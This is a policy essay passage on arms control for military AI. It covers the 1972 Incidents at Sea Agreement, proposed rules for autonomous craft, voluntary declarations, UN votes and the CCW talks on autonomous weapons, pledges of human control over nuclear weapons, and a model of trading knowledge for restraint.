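The agreement did not limit how many ships either side could have or where they could sail. It covered behaviour on and over the high seas:

- Ships had to follow the international rules for preventing collisions and stay well clear of each other's formations.
- Crews could not simulate attacks by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at the other side's ships, or shine searchlights at a ship's bridge.
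- Captains used agreed signals to explain what they were doing.
- Each side gave three to five days' notice of activities that could endanger ships or aircraft.
- Naval attachés exchanged information about incidents, and the two navies met every year to review them.

The ban on aiming weapons reduced misreadings because captains no longer had to guess whether a turning gun was a bluff. The yearly meetings let officers settle complaints privately.

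Most of the evidence suggests that the agreement worked. The US Navy Secretary, John Lehman, said in 1985 that incidents were "way down" from the 1960s and early 1970s. By one often-quoted estimate, serious incidents fell from more than 100 a year in the late 1960s to about 40 afterwards. The political scientist Sean Lynn-Jones called the agreement "a quiet success for arms control" in the title of a 1985 article. The navies also kept meeting in the early 1980s, when relations between their governments were very poor.

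It is harder to say how much of the decline the agreement caused. Relations between the superpowers were improving at the time, which would probably have reduced harassment anyway, and neither navy published a full count of incidents. The agreement also had gaps. It did not cover submerged submarines, and in 1984 a Soviet submarine collided with the American carrier *Kitty Hawk*. In 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in Black Sea waters that Moscow claimed as its own.

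The agreement needed no inspectors because captains could see violations themselves. Neither navy had much to gain by cheating, and both risked losing expensive ships and hundreds of lives in a collision. Such rules work less well when one side uses dangerous behaviour to apply pressure. The United States and China agreed on similar rules for encounters at sea and in the air in 2014 and 2015. Yet the Pentagon counted more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of American aircraft in the two years to October 2023, more than in the previous decade. These are one side's figures, and China blames American patrols near its coast.

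### An agreement for autonomous craft

In a paper for CNAS, Horowitz and Scharre proposed an "international autonomous incidents agreement" modelled on the 1972 US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement. It could cover how close autonomous craft may come to other vessels, how they signal, and what their owner must tell the other side after an accident. It could also make governments as responsible for the actions of autonomous boats as they are for those of crewed ones.

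Some rules may be easier for software to follow than for people. An autonomous boat can keep exactly 500 metres away all night because its software doesn't get bored or angry. Rules could also build on existing signals. Under the international collision rules, a ship that can't manoeuvre shows two red lights at night, one above the other. An autonomous patrol boat could be programmed to recognise these lights and not fire warning shots at a rival's boat drifting with a dead engine.

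Other parts of the 1972 agreement relied on captains' judgement. Ships had to stay "well clear" of each other, but the two sides never settled on a fixed distance. Programmers of autonomous boats need a number, and a rival who knows the number can exploit it. For example, if an autonomous boat has to turn away at 500 metres, a rival could use a few fishing boats to herd it out of a strait.

Governments have less reason to prevent collisions between two drones, because nobody dies, and some might welcome a low-risk way to test a rival. An agreement should probably begin with encounters between drones and crewed ships, where people could die and governments therefore have a stronger interest in rules. No pair of rivals has publicly announced such an agreement. It would apply only to craft that meet in the open, so it would reduce tactical risk and accidental escalation but would not protect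 submarines from being tracked.

### Voluntary declarations

Governments have put more effort into general principles for military AI than into rules for encounters. The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023 and published the final text that November. By November 2024, 58 governments had endorsed it, including most NATO members, Japan and South Korea, but not China, Russia or India.

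States that endorse the declaration promise to test systems for their intended uses, train users to avoid automation bias, have senior officials oversee high-consequence uses, and build in ways to switch off a system that behaves unexpectedly. An early version called for human control over nuclear weapons, but the final text left this out. The declaration is not binding, and nobody checks compliance. The United States has since cut most of the staff of its own weapons-testing office, which suggests the declaration does little to restrain a government that has changed its mind.

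The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). About 60 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a general "call to action" at The Hague in 2023. In Seoul in 2024, a similar number backed a more detailed "blueprint" that included human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but China did not endorse it. Reuters reported that only 35 of the 85 countries at the third summit, held in Spain in February 2026, signed its declaration, and that neither the United States nor China did.

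The summits may still help smaller armed forces write their first rules for AI. They do much less for relations between the largest military powers, which have become less willing to sign as the texts have become more specific.

### Votes at the United Nations

The UN General Assembly includes nearly every state and can act without consensus, but its resolutions on weapons are not binding. In December 2025 it passed a resolution on military AI by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against it, according to the UN record. A separate resolution on autonomous weapons passed by 164 to 6, with China abstaining.

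The United States had supported the previous year's resolution on autonomous weapons. The SIPRI Yearbook chapter *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) attributes the change in the US position partly to the new American administration and to greater international tension. Other countries' support has continued. In October 2026, 163 states backed another resolution, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

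The resolution on military AI led to three days of informal talks in Geneva in June 2026. Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, calls them the first such gathering under UN auspices. The talks covered military AI in general, so delegates could discuss targeting software and escalation as well as autonomous weapons, but they had no mandate to negotiate. Many governments may not yet know what they want. When the UN secretary-general asked for views on military AI, 31 member states replied, compared with 73 for a similar request about autonomous weapons. Bruun and colleagues infer that states have more developed positions on autonomous weapons, which they have discussed for over a decade.

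### The talks on autonomous weapons

The main talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. A group of government experts had a mandate to agree on elements of a new instrument by the end of 2026, without deciding whether it would be binding. The group met formally for 30 days over three years, according to a statement to the United Nations.

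In the experts' talks, support grew for a two-tier approach, which would ban autonomous weapons that can't be used lawfully and restrict the rest. Most states also accepted the phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgment". But while Austria, Pakistan and the Red Cross said the law already requires such control, the United States called it useful guidance.

States disagreed over definitions because they disagreed about which weapons to cover. China, Israel, Russia and the United States insisted on the word "lethal". Most states wanted to drop it because it might exempt weapons that wound people or destroy property. India, Japan and Singapore wanted to cover only weapons that identify, select and engage targets. Most others thought selecting a target already includes identifying it, and feared that listing identification separately would narrow the talks too far.

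Early in the week of the treaty's review conference in November 2026, a clear majority supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that campaigners counted 98 states that backed a binding instrument or were open to one. But the conference works by consensus, so a single state can block a decision. If each of the 128 parties had a 1 per cent chance of objecting, independently of the others, consensus would fail about 72 per cent of the time.

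*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text was cut back during the last night. At about two in the morning, the draft called on states to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to the mention of prohibitions and restrictions. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions had been removed. Løvold criticises the outcome, but JURIST describes the result similarly. The experts will work on an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will then decide whether it should be binding.

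The United States favoured voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already covers autonomous weapons. The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference called the compromise a "significant step forward". The ICRC (2026), the Red Cross body that promotes the laws of war, regretted that there was no clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. The chair's view is reasonable, since the experts' old mandate was about to expire and the talks could have ended. But the new mandate still lets Russia and the United States block a treaty in 2028.

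Supporters of a treaty could negotiate one elsewhere. Bruun and colleagues point to the General Assembly, and to the treaties on anti-personnel mines (1997) and cluster munitions (2008), which states negotiated outside the UN. Russia, China and the United States joined neither treaty, and several European countries have recently left the mine treaty because of Russian threats. A treaty of this kind could still make autonomous weapons harder to sell and less acceptable to use, but it would do little about a clash between American and Russian drones.

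Even a successful treaty would mostly address tactical risk. The talks concentrate on the laws of war, which deal with how weapons affect civilians and soldiers, rather than on how a rival will react to those weapons. The talks also leave out software that recommends targets to people.

### Human control over nuclear weapons

Pledges to keep people in control of nuclear weapons address strategic risk directly. The United States, Britain and France made one jointly in 2022. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea have not joined either pledge.

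The American–Chinese statement is one sentence long and covers only one decision. It doesn't cover the software that warns a president of incoming missiles, though a false warning could be just as dangerous as automatic launch. A broader General Assembly resolution of December 2025 demands human control and oversight of nuclear "command, control and communications systems", including those that use AI. A UN committee had approved it in November by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that the United States and Russia both voted against it. The American vote doesn't necessarily mean that Washington has given up human control over launches, since the resolution covers much more than that.

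On 4 December 2026, a UN conference of the 75 countries in the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control. All nine of those states had boycotted the conference, according to *UN conference warns nuclear nations against AI use* (Lederer, 2026).

Nobody can verify a pledge to keep humans in control of launch decisions, because a computer that recommends a launch looks much like one that can order it. This may not matter much for most governments, since leaders rarely want to give up their most important decision. A pledge would make more difference in a state that fears losing its weapons in a surprise attack and is tempted to automate its response, but such a state also has the most to gain from breaking the pledge.

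| Text or talks | Support | Binding? | Risk addressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration, 2023 | 58 governments by November 2024, without China or Russia | No | Mostly tactical |
| REAIM summit, 2026 | 35 of 85 countries present, without the US or China | No | Mostly tactical |
| UN resolution on military AI, 2025 | 167 to 5, with the US and Russia against | No | Both, but only through discussion |
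| Autonomous weapons talks, 2027–28 | Consensus of the treaty's parties | Undecided | Mostly tactical |
| US–China statement, 2024 | Two states | No | Strategic, launch decisions only |
| UN resolution on nuclear command, 2025 | 115 to 8 in committee, with the US and Russia against | No | Strategic, including warning systems |

None of these would limit a submarine tracker or slow the targeting of conventional forces. They also contain no procedure for two navies to follow after their drones collide.

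### Trading knowledge for restraint

A leading state could also offer its rival something in return for restraint. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a bargain in which the leading state shares some of its discoveries and the lagging state agrees not to pursue a dangerous technology. The paper compares this to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to build them and get help with civilian nuclear power.

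In the model, two states build up knowledge, and neither knows when the next discovery will come. Each discovery brings some benefit, but some new technologies turn out to harm both states. The first state to reach a major milestone, such as transformative AI, gains a large prize, and the other suffers a loss. At each stage, the states choose whether to do research and whether to share what they have found.

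A simpler deal, in which the leader pays the laggard to stay out of the race, would collapse. Suppose the leader is three steps ahead and gains one step a year, and the laggard has no real chance of winning once it is more than five steps behind. After three years of payments, the gap is six steps. The leader no longer needs to pay, because the laggard can no longer credibly threaten to start racing again. The laggard can foresee this, so it refuses the deal at the start. A single large payment fails too, because the laggard can take the money and race anyway.

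If the leader shares knowledge instead, the gap stays at three steps. The laggard could still race if the leader stopped sharing, so the leader has a continuing reason to keep its promise. The laggard also avoids repeating the leader's mistakes, because the leader has already tested what it shares.

The bargain depends on how far the laggard is behind the leader. When the prize for winning and the benefits of ordinary discoveries are both high, a laggard very close behind has too good a chance of winning to give up, and one very far behind poses too little threat to get a deal. If ordinary discoveries are worth little, a distant laggard may need less persuasion to stay out of the race.

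Stafford and Trager also find that such bargains can work when neither side can monitor the other perfectly. This challenges the claim that rivals never accept what they can't verify. Part of their reasoning is that the side in the lead can hide a discovery only by keeping it out of commercial products, which costs it money. This argument fits civilian AI better than military AI, because an armed force can use a secret discovery for years without selling anything.

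The nuclear precedent is encouraging but disputed. About 40 countries can build nuclear weapons, but only nine have. Stafford and Trager think help with civilian nuclear technology was an important reason for restraint in countries such as Egypt and Ukraine, though they accept that American protection of allies also mattered. Critics reply that this help spread the means to build bombs. India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a reactor that Canada supplied for peaceful purposes.

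The objection that sharing technology helps a rival arm itself is stronger for AI than for nuclear power. A reactor operator still needs special plants to make a bomb, and inspectors know what those plants look like. But an engineer can retrain a shared image model built for crop surveys to find tanks, without a factory that inspectors could see. The bargain requires one technology that the leading state can share and another that the lagging state can give up, and the two are often hard to separate in general-purpose AI.

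Knowledge about safety is the easiest kind to share. In 1962 a Pentagon official publicly described the electronic locks that prevent unauthorised use of American nuclear weapons, partly in the hope that the Soviet Union would adopt similar ones. A modern equivalent might be a method for stopping a drone at a border when its navigation fails. It would do little to help a rival attack, and the state that shared it would benefit from fewer stray drones. Sharing a method for making targeting software reliable in fog would be much riskier, because it would also help the rival hit the sharing state's ships.
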